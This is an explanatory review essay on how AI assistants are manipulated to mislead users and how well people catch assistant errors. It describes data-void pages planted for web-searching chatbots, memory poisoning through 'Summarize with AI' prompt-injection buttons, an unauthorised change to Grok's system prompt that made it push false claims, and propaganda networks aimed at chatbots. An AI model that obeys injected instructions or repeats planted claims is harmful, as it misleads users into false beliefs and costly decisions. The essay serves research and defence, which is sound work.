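Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested the method more systematically in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. They invented 56 harmless claims, such as that small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow are always red, and published one web page about each. Then they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the claims in a neutral, excited or sceptical tone.

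The planted page appeared in 31% of the 504 answers, including those that only listed it as a source or cited it with a warning. About 22% of all answers presented its content without a warning. Pages on obscure new sites never appeared, while pages on a well-established site appeared in 56% of answers. Claims tied to a recent event appeared most often and conspiracy theories least often, perhaps because the assistants treat questions about conspiracies more cautiously.

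These figures apply only to people who ask about the planted claim itself. A deceiver would first have to get people to ask, for instance by praising an unknown supplement in a parents' forum and urging everyone to look it up. AI search tools also don't always repeat planted claims. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes researchers who got four AI search tools to cite an invented concept but had little success with other topics.

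Planted misinformation can also affect AI answers about well-known subjects. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), online groups that deliberately publish misinformation for AI systems once got DuckDuckGo's AI summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

Companies also sell this kind of influence. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, traced a network of accounts that publish promotional articles for paying clients on three Chinese content platforms. They attributed about 466,000 such articles to the 1,985 accounts they analysed. They then asked nine American and Chinese assistants for recommendations in the categories the network promotes. Of the pages that the assistants cited and the researchers could retrieve, between 4.5% and 20% came from the network, depending on how strictly the researchers defined a match.

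Eight of the assistants named the network's clients in 52% of answers, compared with 68% for leading brands in the same categories. Tang and colleagues regard this as evidence that the articles work, but they didn't compare answers with and without the articles, and some clients might have been named anyway. The evidence is more direct for a road-bike brand. Baidu's assistant twice called it the "king" of a hierarchy of makers, and about half the references behind the assistant's answers had the brand or that hierarchy in their titles.

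### How a false preference outlasts the click

A planted web page can affect anyone whose question leads the assistant to read it, while poisoned memory affects one user at a time but can influence the answers that user gets for months.

Many assistants save notes about a user, such as a preferred writing style or project details, and consult them in later conversations. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were trying to add themselves to these notes through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. Along with a request to summarize the page, the text contains an instruction to remember the company as a source to trust or recommend.

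If the assistant obeys, it saves the instruction as though the user had chosen it, and the instruction remains after the user closes the page. Microsoft gives the hypothetical example of a finance chief who asks an assistant to compare cloud providers, gets a strong recommendation for one of them and signs an expensive contract. The instruction came from a summary button on a blog, which the finance chief clicked several weeks earlier and has forgotten.

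This is a form of prompt injection, which is possible because a language model receives the user's request and any web pages it reads as the same kind of text. One defence Microsoft lists is for the assistant to treat outside content differently from the user's own words. But a summary button puts the company's text where the user's words normally go, so the assistant may treat that text as the user's own.

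Microsoft's researchers found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies over 60 days, in links that appeared in email traffic. All 31 were real businesses, in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Ready-made tools had made the technique easy to use.

These figures count attempts only. Microsoft didn't measure how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or whether anyone got worse advice. It notes that the technique's effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. However, *MemoryDojo* (2026), a set of tests for planted memories, found that they affected every memory system it covered, though to very different degrees.

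A company that only wants more customers could inadvertently help scammers. Microsoft points out that many of these websites have comment sections. An assistant that has learned to trust the site may also trust a comment a scammer has posted there.

### The change to Grok's instructions

The operator of an assistant writes standing instructions, called a system prompt, that the model receives with every conversation. Early on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the instructions of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that Grok made false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa for several hours, even when people had asked about something else. DW's *How trustworthy are AI fact checks?* (2025) shows one such reply to a question about the broadcaster HBO.

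People who were using Grok to check posts on X had no reason to think that somebody had tampered with it.

Grok's developer, xAI, called the change unauthorised. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* reports that the change bypassed the company's review process and that xAI didn't disclose who was responsible. Users therefore have only the company's word that an insider acted alone. According to Grok's own output, its instructions told it to accept the genocide claim as real and mention it even in unrelated answers. This fits what users saw, but *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns that Grok isn't a reliable source about itself, because language models can make things up.

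People noticed the change because Grok's replies mentioned South Africa even when the question was about something unrelated, such as HBO, and because its replies on X are public, so users could compare them. If the new instructions had affected only questions about South Africa, the answers would have looked like ordinary mistakes or opinions. In a private chatbot, each user would have seen only their own answers.

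Even a noticeable change can be hard to trace. Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that xAI hadn't said whether the same change had caused this.

xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review and set up a team to monitor its answers around the clock. It had already blamed an unauthorised change in February 2025, when Grok briefly censored certain sources, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalls. Published instructions let outsiders spot a suspicious edit, but only if they match the ones actually in use. They also wouldn't reveal a bias that came from the model's training.

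### Does Russia "groom" chatbots?

Governments have an interest in what chatbots tell people. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*.

Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports a warning by the American Sunlight Project, a research group, that the Russian disinformation network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. The tactic, which the group called "LLM grooming", is to publish so many false articles that language models absorb them in training or find them in web searches. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims a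 third of the time.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes this. In April 2025 its researchers put 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question 32 times in total. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported the false claim, and 8% linked to a Pravda site. The table shows which questions produced the links:

| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers with a Pravda link |
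|---|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Taken from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Obscure claims from Pravda sites | 5 | 160 | 20 |

The researchers conclude that chatbots cite Pravda sites mainly where reliable sources are missing. They also criticise NewsGuard for choosing obscure questions, not publishing all of them, and failing to separate answers that repeated a claim from those that identified it as disinformation. A University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2025) reports a quick retest in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the claims NewsGuard had used.

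This is good evidence that an ordinary user would encounter Pravda's claims much less than a third of the time. But it doesn't show that grooming fails, because a model that learned a false claim in training could repeat it without linking to anything. The low rate of false answers is more reassuring, though it comes from only 13 questions asked on one day.

Grooming and data voids are also compatible explanations. A network that publishes invented details about a subject nobody else covers is deliberately filling a data void, as Guerra and colleagues did with their planted pages. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* acknowledges that people can create such voids artificially, and Lawfare argues that some chatbot failures are unintended while others result from deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems.

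Russia isn't alone in trying this. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website for a fake American think tank, built by an advertising firm that the Israeli government paid nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. The site published about a hundred "reports" in nine days as part of an effort to make chatbots more favourable to Israel. The size of such a campaign reflects how much its sponsors are willing to spend, but doesn't show whether the campaign works.

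### Newer tests of chatbots on propaganda

In the August 2026 experiment by NPR and NewsGuard, mentioned earlier, six chatbots were asked two questions about each of 15 false stories, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. Huo reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. For example, when asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six rejected the premise.

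NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it was right from the beginning and reached the correct conclusion. Meta AI failed on a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, which it attributed to a French magazine that had never published it. It said it couldn't confirm the story, but not until the sixth paragraph.

When NPR compared the chatbots with search engines, it counted only complete failures, and the search engines did worse. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. The chatbots' practical advantage may be even larger, since a person who sees one good link among several bad ones still has to pick the right one.

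Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context, and DuckDuckGo made a similar complaint. The test covered only propaganda that NewsGuard had already identified, and only in English. Huo cites another study in which models gave more positive answers about China's government when researchers asked in Chinese.

In January 2026, NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in the news, and its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that they repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. NewsGuard tested the same 11 services in May, again with ten claims. With so few claims, changing one or two can noticeably change the result. NewsGuard also picks claims that are both false and spreading, so 28% isn't an error rate for everyday questions.

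The NPR test and NewsGuard's audits also include only false stories, so they can't measure discernment.

### What changes when people delegate

Someone who found Germain's ranking through an ordinary search would see a personal website whose author had ranked himself first. The accounts that Tang and colleagues studied pose as experts or news outlets, but those on the video platform Bilibili have a median of nine followers. Readers lose these warning signs when an assistant restates the claims confidently. The answer may include a link, but Germain argues that people now rarely click on it.

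Assistants can also warn users about problems that most people would miss. In NPR's test, ChatGPT told the user that the reported number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media. The safety of users who delegate this judgment therefore depends on whether the assistant notices the problem and mentions it.

It also lets a deceiver reach many people by compromising one system. In the invented example from the beginning, a user judged 60% of items correctly alone and 30% when the assistant was wrong. If 1,000 such people judged the same false story alone, about 400 would believe it. If they all asked one compromised assistant, about 700 would, leaving fewer people to tell the others that the story was false. They would also tend to make the same mistake at the same time, which could matter a great deal on election day or during a bank run.

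A reasonable reply to this single-point-of-failure argument is that a central system is also easier to repair. xAI could stop Grok's false claims for every user by restoring its instructions, whereas nobody can withdraw a rumour from 400 separate people. But repairing the assistant doesn't correct the beliefs of people who have already read its answers, unless the company contacts them.

Asking a second assistant helps if the same problem doesn't affect both. The change to Grok's instructions, for example, would not have affected another company's chatbot. A second assistant helps less against planted pages because different assistants search the same web. Germain's page fooled both Google's and OpenAI's products, and all nine assistants that Tang and colleagues tested cited the promotional network.

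Asking the same assistant to check its own answer is less promising. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert whom Huo interviewed, recommends telling a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again, because the second answer is usually better. Microsoft similarly suggests asking an assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and provide references. This is good advice for careless mistakes, but anyone who has poisoned the assistant's memory or altered its instructions will influence the second answer too, and a repeated search may find the same planted page. ChatGPT did identify Germain's title as fake when Gizmodo pressed it, but by then it could find articles exposing the trick.

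### Defences and how well they work

Asking sceptical questions helps somewhat against planted pages. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, the planted page appeared in 28% of answers to sceptical questions and 31% of answers to neutral ones, a difference that could easily be chance. But when an assistant used or cited the page, it added a warning 41% of the time for sceptical questions and only 16% for neutral ones. Overall, sceptical wording cut the share of answers that presented planted content without a warning from 25% to about 15%.

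Users can also check things outside the conversation. Germain suggests relying on AI for common knowledge, where many sources agree, but opening the original source for anything about health or money. Most assistants let users view and delete saved memories, and reading them is a better test for poisoning than asking the assistant about it. But few people will think to look, and a planted note naming a trusted company may look like a preference they saved themselves.

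The companies' defences are harder to judge. Microsoft filters known patterns of prompt injection and monitors for new ones, but gives no success rates. Gizmodo's *Google's spam policies now apply to attempts to manipulate AI* explains that Google treats attempts to manipulate its AI answers as spam and can lower offending sites in its rankings or remove them. Google added this to its written spam policies in May 2026, three months after Germain's test. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) notes that the update clarified existing rules without adding any, so the announcement itself isn't evidence that manipulation has become harder.

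Developers can also remove known propaganda from training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports excluding the Pravda network's sites from the training data of a language model for European languages. This should limit grooming through training, but it can't protect an assistant that later finds the same articles by searching the web.

Tang and colleagues say that looking for suspicious text isn't enough, because each promotional article reads like an ordinary one. It works better to look at how accounts behave, so their method flags accounts that, for example, promote several clients or post about the same client within a day of other accounts. When they checked it against 72 accounts that a person had labelled, about 92% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the network, and it flagged about 92% of the network's accounts in the sample. This is the most encouraging result for any of these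 defences, though the sample was small and the people running the network could change how its accounts behave once platforms start looking for these patterns.

Reliable information is also a defence. Huo reports research by Wack and others in which including fact-checking articles in the training data greatly improved models' answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* suggests that search companies should work with news organisations to cover neglected subjects in advance, and should warn users when good sources are scarce. Advance coverage would help with foreseeable subjects, such as the rules for an upcoming election, but not with a supplement whose name a scammer has just invented. If asked about that supplement, the most useful thing an assistant could say is that it found only one source.

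## Spotting fake news unaided after a month of AI help

When an assistant is compromised or can't find reliable sources, its users have to rely on their own judgement. Regularly watching an AI examine claims might sharpen that judgement, or it might weaken from lack of use. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested this by following 67 people in the US and UK for four weeks.

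### Three tests in every session

The participants completed 40-minute sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4. They judged whether headlines with pictures were real news or fabrications made with AI, such as a report of violent clashes in San Francisco over same-sex marriage. Each session had three tests:

- **Before.** People judged four new items alone, two real and two fabricated.
- **With.** They discussed the same four items with a chatbot, for up to nine exchanges each, and judged them again.
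- **After.** They judged four more new items alone.

The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, and Rani and colleagues adapted its instructions from the conversations about conspiracy theories. It could search the web and check the pictures for signs of manipulation. If a person had judged an item wrongly, it argued for the right answer. Otherwise, it confirmed their judgement.

The "before" and "after" tests both measure unaided accuracy. At weeks 2 and 4, people took the "before" test two weeks after their last conversation with the chatbot, so it measures what they had retained. They took the "after" test minutes after the chatbot had done much of the judging for them. That score also reflects tiredness and any habit of relying on the chatbot, both of which may wear off by the next day. The "before" score is therefore the better measure of lasting skill. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted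 Verification*, similarly argues that a test of what people have learned needs new claims, a delay and a comparison group.

### Which score fell by 15 points

Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. People changed their minds in 81% of the conversations they began with a wrong judgement, and kept 99% of their correct judgements.

The widely quoted fall of 15.3 points between week 0 and week 4 is in the "after" score. The "before" score fell by 6.8 points, which could be chance (p = .127). The results are compatible with anything from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point rise in that score, a range that includes a serious loss of skill but at most a small gain.

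Rani and colleagues suggest that the "after" score fell more steeply because of short-term dependence on the chatbot or mental fatigue, and that people partly recovered between sessions. Fatigue could explain this only if it got worse from one session to the next, since people were also tired at the end of the first. But the two falls may not really differ, because the gap between them is 8.5 points and its margin of error is about 12 points, by a rough calculation from the paper's figures. Unaided accuracy may have fallen by about 11 points in both tests.

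In the "after" score, accuracy on fabricated items dropped by about 26 points over the month, while accuracy on real items barely changed. People seem to have got worse at telling real items from fabricated ones. If they had only become more trusting, they should have accepted more of the real items too, unless they were already accepting nearly all of them. Rani and colleagues think that people who had learned to trust the AI's checking may have stopped scrutinising suspicious items themselves.

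This result is based on few judgements. Each "after" test had only two new fabricated items, so the 67 participants judged fabrications at most 134 times per session. A 26-point fall therefore means about 35 more mistakes.

### Other explanations for the fall

The study had no group that did the same tests without AI, and people may do worse in a third session because they are bored with the task. The researchers paid $8 per session and a $3 bonus for completing all three, which gave participants a reason to finish but not to try hard.

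The fabrications may also have been harder in week 4. The researchers spread only 49 items across the three sessions. Trattner warns that a difference in scores between two sets of items doesn't measure learning or skill loss unless researchers have shown that the sets are equally difficult.

Of the 105 people recruited, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded another ten for failing attention checks. These losses can't explain the fall, because the study compared the same 67 people at different times. But those who left might have responded differently to a month with the chatbot.

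The researchers started with 55 items and removed the six that their AI misjudged, so the 21-point gain comes only from items the AI judged correctly. In ordinary use, roughly one item in nine would have come with bad advice. The study therefore can't show how people cope when the assistant is wrong. It may also exaggerate dependence, since people have little reason to keep checking a chatbot they never catch in a mistake.

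### How the press reported it

Unaided performance fell by 6.8 points from where people started, as measured by the "before" score. MIT News reports a fall of 15 points "compared to before the study started", but that figure is measured from the "after" test at week 0, which people took after talking to the chatbot about four items. *Your brain on AI*, by Conner-Simons, also describes people as 15% worse without AI than they were before. The MIT News article mentions the small number of items as a limitation, but not the missing comparison group.

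Readers can easily come away with this reading because the paper's abstract gives the 15.3-point fall without explaining that people had just used the chatbot. MIT Media Lab describes the result more carefully on its page about the study, writing that people "did not necessarily get better" at spotting misinformation on their own.

MIT News also reports that about a quarter of participants felt they were improving even as their performance declined. These were 18 people whose written comments became more positive about what the AI had taught them. The paper gives the decline only for the whole group, so it isn't clear whether these 18 got worse.

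The paper also describes "Dependency Developers", the one-fifth of participants who, according to the researchers, slid into passively accepting the AI's guidance. Its example is a person who admitted being "fairly passive" by week 4, but it uses the same quote from the same person as an example of "Growing Skeptics", who distanced themselves from the AI. These categories are probably too loose to support much.

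### Do chatbots teach better by asking?

Danry told MIT News that AIs that "tell" people the answer are more likely to foster reliance, while those that "ask" are better at teaching. This is plausible, since answering a question takes some thought. The study's evidence comes from an exploratory analysis in which another AI model labelled the chatbot's strategies and the researchers correlated them with accuracy on fabricated items.

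When the chatbot asked guiding questions, such as which details the person could verify, people tended to be slightly less accurate during the conversation (r = −0.18) and more accurate afterwards (r = 0.29). The first correlation could easily be chance. The second is only just significant (p = .047), and the researchers calculated dozens of correlations. Judging from the percentages in the paper, the chatbot asked guiding questions in 40 of the 48 cases analysed, leaving only eight for comparison.

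Guiding questions correlated most strongly with the "before" score (r = 0.46). Rani and colleagues suggest from this that questions may lead to learning, which is possible if the benefit carried over from earlier sessions. But people's existing skill may instead have affected how often the chatbot asked questions. It argued with people who were wrong and agreed with people who were right, so those already good at spotting fabrications gave it little to correct and perhaps more opportunity to ask questions. This would also explain why people whose chatbot tended to give away the answer at the start did worse on the "before" test (r = −0.31).

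Not every kind of question was associated with better results. When the chatbot asked people how confident they were, their accuracy afterwards tended to be lower (r = −0.42).

To find out whether asking people questions teaches them more than telling them the answers, researchers have to assign people to the two methods at random. Churina, Jaidka and colleagues came close to this in *Althea* (2026), where they randomly assigned 640 Americans to get verdicts with evidence from an AI system, to explore the evidence with its guidance and form their own judgement, or to read unrelated news. Ten days later, people judged new claims without the system. The researchers later recruited another 321 people, who checked the first set of claims by searching on their own.

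| Group | Accuracy right after the task | Accuracy on new claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| AI verdict with evidence | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| AI guidance | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |
| Searching alone | 73.2% | 77.1% |

People who got guidance from the AI learned no more than people who got verdicts, and neither group learned detectably more than people who had only read the news. Neither group clearly got worse either, though the study could have missed a difference of several points in either direction. Even on claims people had already checked with the AI, accuracy fell from about 85% to 58% in ten days.

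The result for people who searched alone is striking but less reliable. Only 46% of them returned for the second test, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups, and people who come back to judge claims without help may be unusually diligent. They had also practised the way they were tested, while the AI groups had to work without a tool they had used before. Churina and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

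Trattner describes a similar experiment with 552 Americans. Some saw an AI's answer immediately, while others had to look at evidence and make their own judgement first. About eight days later, the evidence-first group was no better at judging new claims and may have been slightly worse (p = .052). Asking people to think first may still help in some form, but these two experiments suggest that a single session isn't enough.

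### Giving up sooner

The "after" score might fall because people put in less effort once the chatbot is gone. Studies of other tasks provide good evidence for this. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Some could use GPT-5 for a series of fraction or reading problems, and the rest worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems, which people could skip without penalty.

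| Final three problems | Solved after AI help | Solved without AI throughout | Skipped after AI help | Skipped without AI throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants could avoid exclusion by copying the AI's answers. The second experiment based exclusions on an unaided test, and the drop in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6. In all three experiments, the rise in skipping was about half as large as the drop in solved problems, so giving up might explain up to half of that drop.

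In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. The two groups had done about equally well on an easy test at the start, but they chose how to use the AI, and people who ask for hints may care more about learning. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same limitation. In that study, people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items per minute without it, while those who hadn't asked solved 3.86.

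Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after 10 to 15 minutes of AI use, so their results can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day. These results make it more believable that a score measured after AI use can fall without any lasting loss of skill.

### Endoscopists who lost their AI

MIT News compares the fake-news study to a 2025 study of doctors by Budzyń and colleagues, the best-known evidence that professionals lose skill after using AI. The 19 experienced endoscopists in that study worked at four Polish centres, where they used a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it.

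*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, and a missed adenoma can have serious consequences.

But the study doesn't show that the AI caused the fall. It had no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), critics also objected that the researchers hadn't reported how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and that the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths hadn't fallen significantly. If the doctors had become worse at seeing adenomas, we would expect those two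 measures to fall too.

A newer study found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The six experienced doctors did so in 28.3% of examinations before the AI and 27.2% after it. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% afterwards. But the doctors with the highest detection rates did most of the later examinations, and after the researchers adjusted for who did each examination, there was almost no difference from before the AI.

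This is reassuring, but it isn't a controlled experiment either. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their improvement could have hidden a loss of skill. The experienced doctors didn't find more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Their results also don't rule out a fall of up to about 5 points.

Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were switching between examinations with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The fake-news study fits the same pattern if its "after" score fell more than its "before" score.

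### Lost skill or missed practice

There is fairly good evidence that AI help does not lastingly improve people's ability to judge news. The fake-news study rules out an improvement of more than a point or two, and the randomised comparison by Churina and colleagues found none. A lasting loss is possible, but nobody has demonstrated one.

People who delegate could still end up less skilled than if they had kept practicing. Trattner cites a working paper that offers some longer-term evidence from schools. It tracked 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months and estimated that their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell after they started using AI. However, the students weren't randomly assigned to use it, and adults who check the occasional headline give up far less practice.

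*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a way to measure the effect in the workplace. An organisation would give its teams an AI checking tool in random order until all had it, and regularly test how well everyone checks information unaided. Teams still waiting for the tool would be the comparison group that the studies of fake news and endoscopy lacked. The organisation could also give randomly chosen teams extra unaided practice to see whether this prevents a decline.

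## Showing evidence, warnings or partial answers instead of a verdict

AI help doesn't seem to make people better at judging information in the long run, so they need ways to catch an assistant's mistakes while they are using it. A verdict alone gives them little to check. Researchers have tried showing evidence, giving partial answers, making people answer first, adding warnings and bringing in a second assistant. But when people reject more of the assistant's wrong answers, they often reject more of its right ones too.

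### Evidence beside the verdict

The most direct approach is to show people the documents behind a verdict. Warren and colleagues tested this with 208 people, who each saw an AI system's verdicts on eight claims. One claim, which the system rated false, was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. Participants could open two documents, one of which explained that the claim came from a misrepresented quote. They then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

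Participants used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. The second figure is much lower than in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, where people followed nearly three quarters of the wrong answers they got. But participants here lost nothing by choosing more research, and the level of certainty the system displayed also affected their choices. Everyone could open the documents, so the experiment didn't measure how much the documents helped.

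The study does show that people will read evidence if it is easy to reach. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened one. Warren and colleagues report that in earlier studies, only 10% to 28% of people clicked links to outside websites. In trial sessions, people concentrated so much on the documents that they often ignored the AI. That would have been a good result for someone worried about deception, but the researchers changed the task to draw attention back to the AI.

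Evidence protects people only if it is accurate. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources and told participants to treat the sources as reasonably reliable. Some participants took statistics as a sign of a respectable source, but anyone who plants a misleading web page can invent statistics.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested what happens when people have to find the evidence themselves. They gave 199 people six factual questions, a chatbot that was wrong about half the time, and a button that opened a Google search. A browser extension recorded the pages people visited. Of the 199, 82 visited ordinary websites on every question and 63 never visited any. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look for evidence.

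Visiting more websites wasn't associated with higher accuracy, even when the chatbot was wrong. One likely reason is that the researchers used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so a quick search could seem to confirm it.

### Source passages or an AI's explanation

Reading whole documents takes time, so an assistant could select the relevant passages or explain how the source supports its answer. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared these options by asking 162 people to check facts, such as where a study took place, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers they checked were wrong.

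One group could open the full article, another saw three paragraphs selected by a keyword search, and the third saw an AI-written explanation. The first two columns of figures are calculated from the average accuracy and acceptance rates:

| What people saw | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Overall accuracy | Seconds per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 91% | 85.7% | 45.8 |
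| Three passages | 81% | 84% | 83.1% | 33.0 |
| AI explanation | 40% | 98% | 80.8% | 25.4 |

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, but people made different kinds of mistakes. Those with the explanation missed more than half of the wrong answers. Those with the passages caught most of the wrong answers but rejected about one in six right answers, perhaps because three paragraphs didn't always contain enough information to confirm them.

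Irons and colleagues think the passages worked better because they only helped people find information, while the explanation also told them what to decide. However, the explanation they tested was an especially poor check. The instructions said that "a different AI" would check each answer, but the researchers had asked the same model to justify its answer. For some wrong answers, the model explained why they were wrong instead. An honest checker would probably help more. The test is still relevant to deception because a compromised assistant would also argue for its own answer.

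### Two possible answers, or many small questions

An assistant could also leave part of the judgement to the user. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of doing this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using questions that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was unsure about. One was to show people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%.

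People gained 17.4 points on questions the model got right and 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and only the first gain was significant. Xu and colleagues regard this as overreliance and report that people tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct. By a rough calculation, though, the difference between the two gains may be due to chance.

Unlike in the puzzle experiments, people also didn't do worse when the model was wrong, which is encouraging. The second answer may have protected them, but no group saw a single answer for comparison. People also got so few of these questions right alone that a wrong suggestion could hardly lower their scores.

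In the second method, the model split each question into about nine smaller ones, and people answered those for which the model's uncertainty was highest. The model then combined the answers. This method helped less overall, but Xu and colleagues found no sign that its benefit depended on the model being right. The reason is unclear because the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether people saw the model's own answers to the smaller questions.

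Splitting the question raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but lowered it by about 42 points on graduate-level science. These figures are very uncertain because the researchers had fewer than 200 questions from eight datasets.

Dividing the question into smaller ones made no difference on the three datasets about deception. People were supposed to judge whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously, but the model asked them about the subject of the conversation, such as gardening. An assistant that divides up a question also decides what people will look at, so a deceptive one could leave out the part that would expose it.

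### Answering before seeing the verdict

Cognitive forcing means designing an assistant so that people have to think before accepting its answer, for example by giving their own answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several such designs on decisions about nutrition. They reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

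Answering first doesn't stop people from abandoning a right answer. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, all the students answered first, and the assistant still persuaded many of them to give up answers they were almost certain about.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked people to predict someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want a second meeting. Participants then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation and could change their own. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 49% to 73% of the time, depending on the task, and otherwise followed the AI. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they switched only 36% to 59% of the time. Everyone answered before seeing the advice, so the experiment can't show whether answering first helped.

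The kind of thinking people have to do also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Those who did an exercise about assumptions missed the fewest errors, those who did no exercise missed more, and those who did a "what if" exercise missed the most. Only the difference between the two exercises was statistically significant, but it is a reason not to assume that any extra thinking will help.

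### Warnings and tone

A general warning that the chatbot can make mistakes is much easier to add. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research relevant to the assistants that organisations such as companies and hospitals offer to the public, and concluded that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they covered.

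In one trial, a "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warning did not significantly change how far medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Another experiment lowered people's general trust in AI, but individual false statements from an AI influenced them just as much. With "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment, more people noticed the bias, but most still chose a sponsored book.

Blanchard and colleagues find more promise in telling people where an assistant tends to fail. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) did this for three kinds of task, and people became better at detecting the AI's errors. This approach suits known weaknesses, but nobody can predict which questions an attacker will choose.

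A warning may not protect the company much either. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. Rulings like this give companies a reason to prevent errors instead of only warning about them.

A warm tone can work against a warning. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, half of the chatbots were neutral, while the others gave the same answers with emojis and openings such as "Amazing question!" When the chatbot was wrong, the warm version roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with it (p = .030).

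Warmth raised the odds of agreeing with the chatbot by almost as much when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong, though the result for right answers narrowly missed significance (p = .057). Warmth may therefore make people more agreeable in general, rather than specifically worse at noticing errors. It didn't significantly reduce accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, possibly because some of the people who agreed with the warm chatbot would otherwise have picked a different wrong answer from the four options.

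### Asking a second assistant

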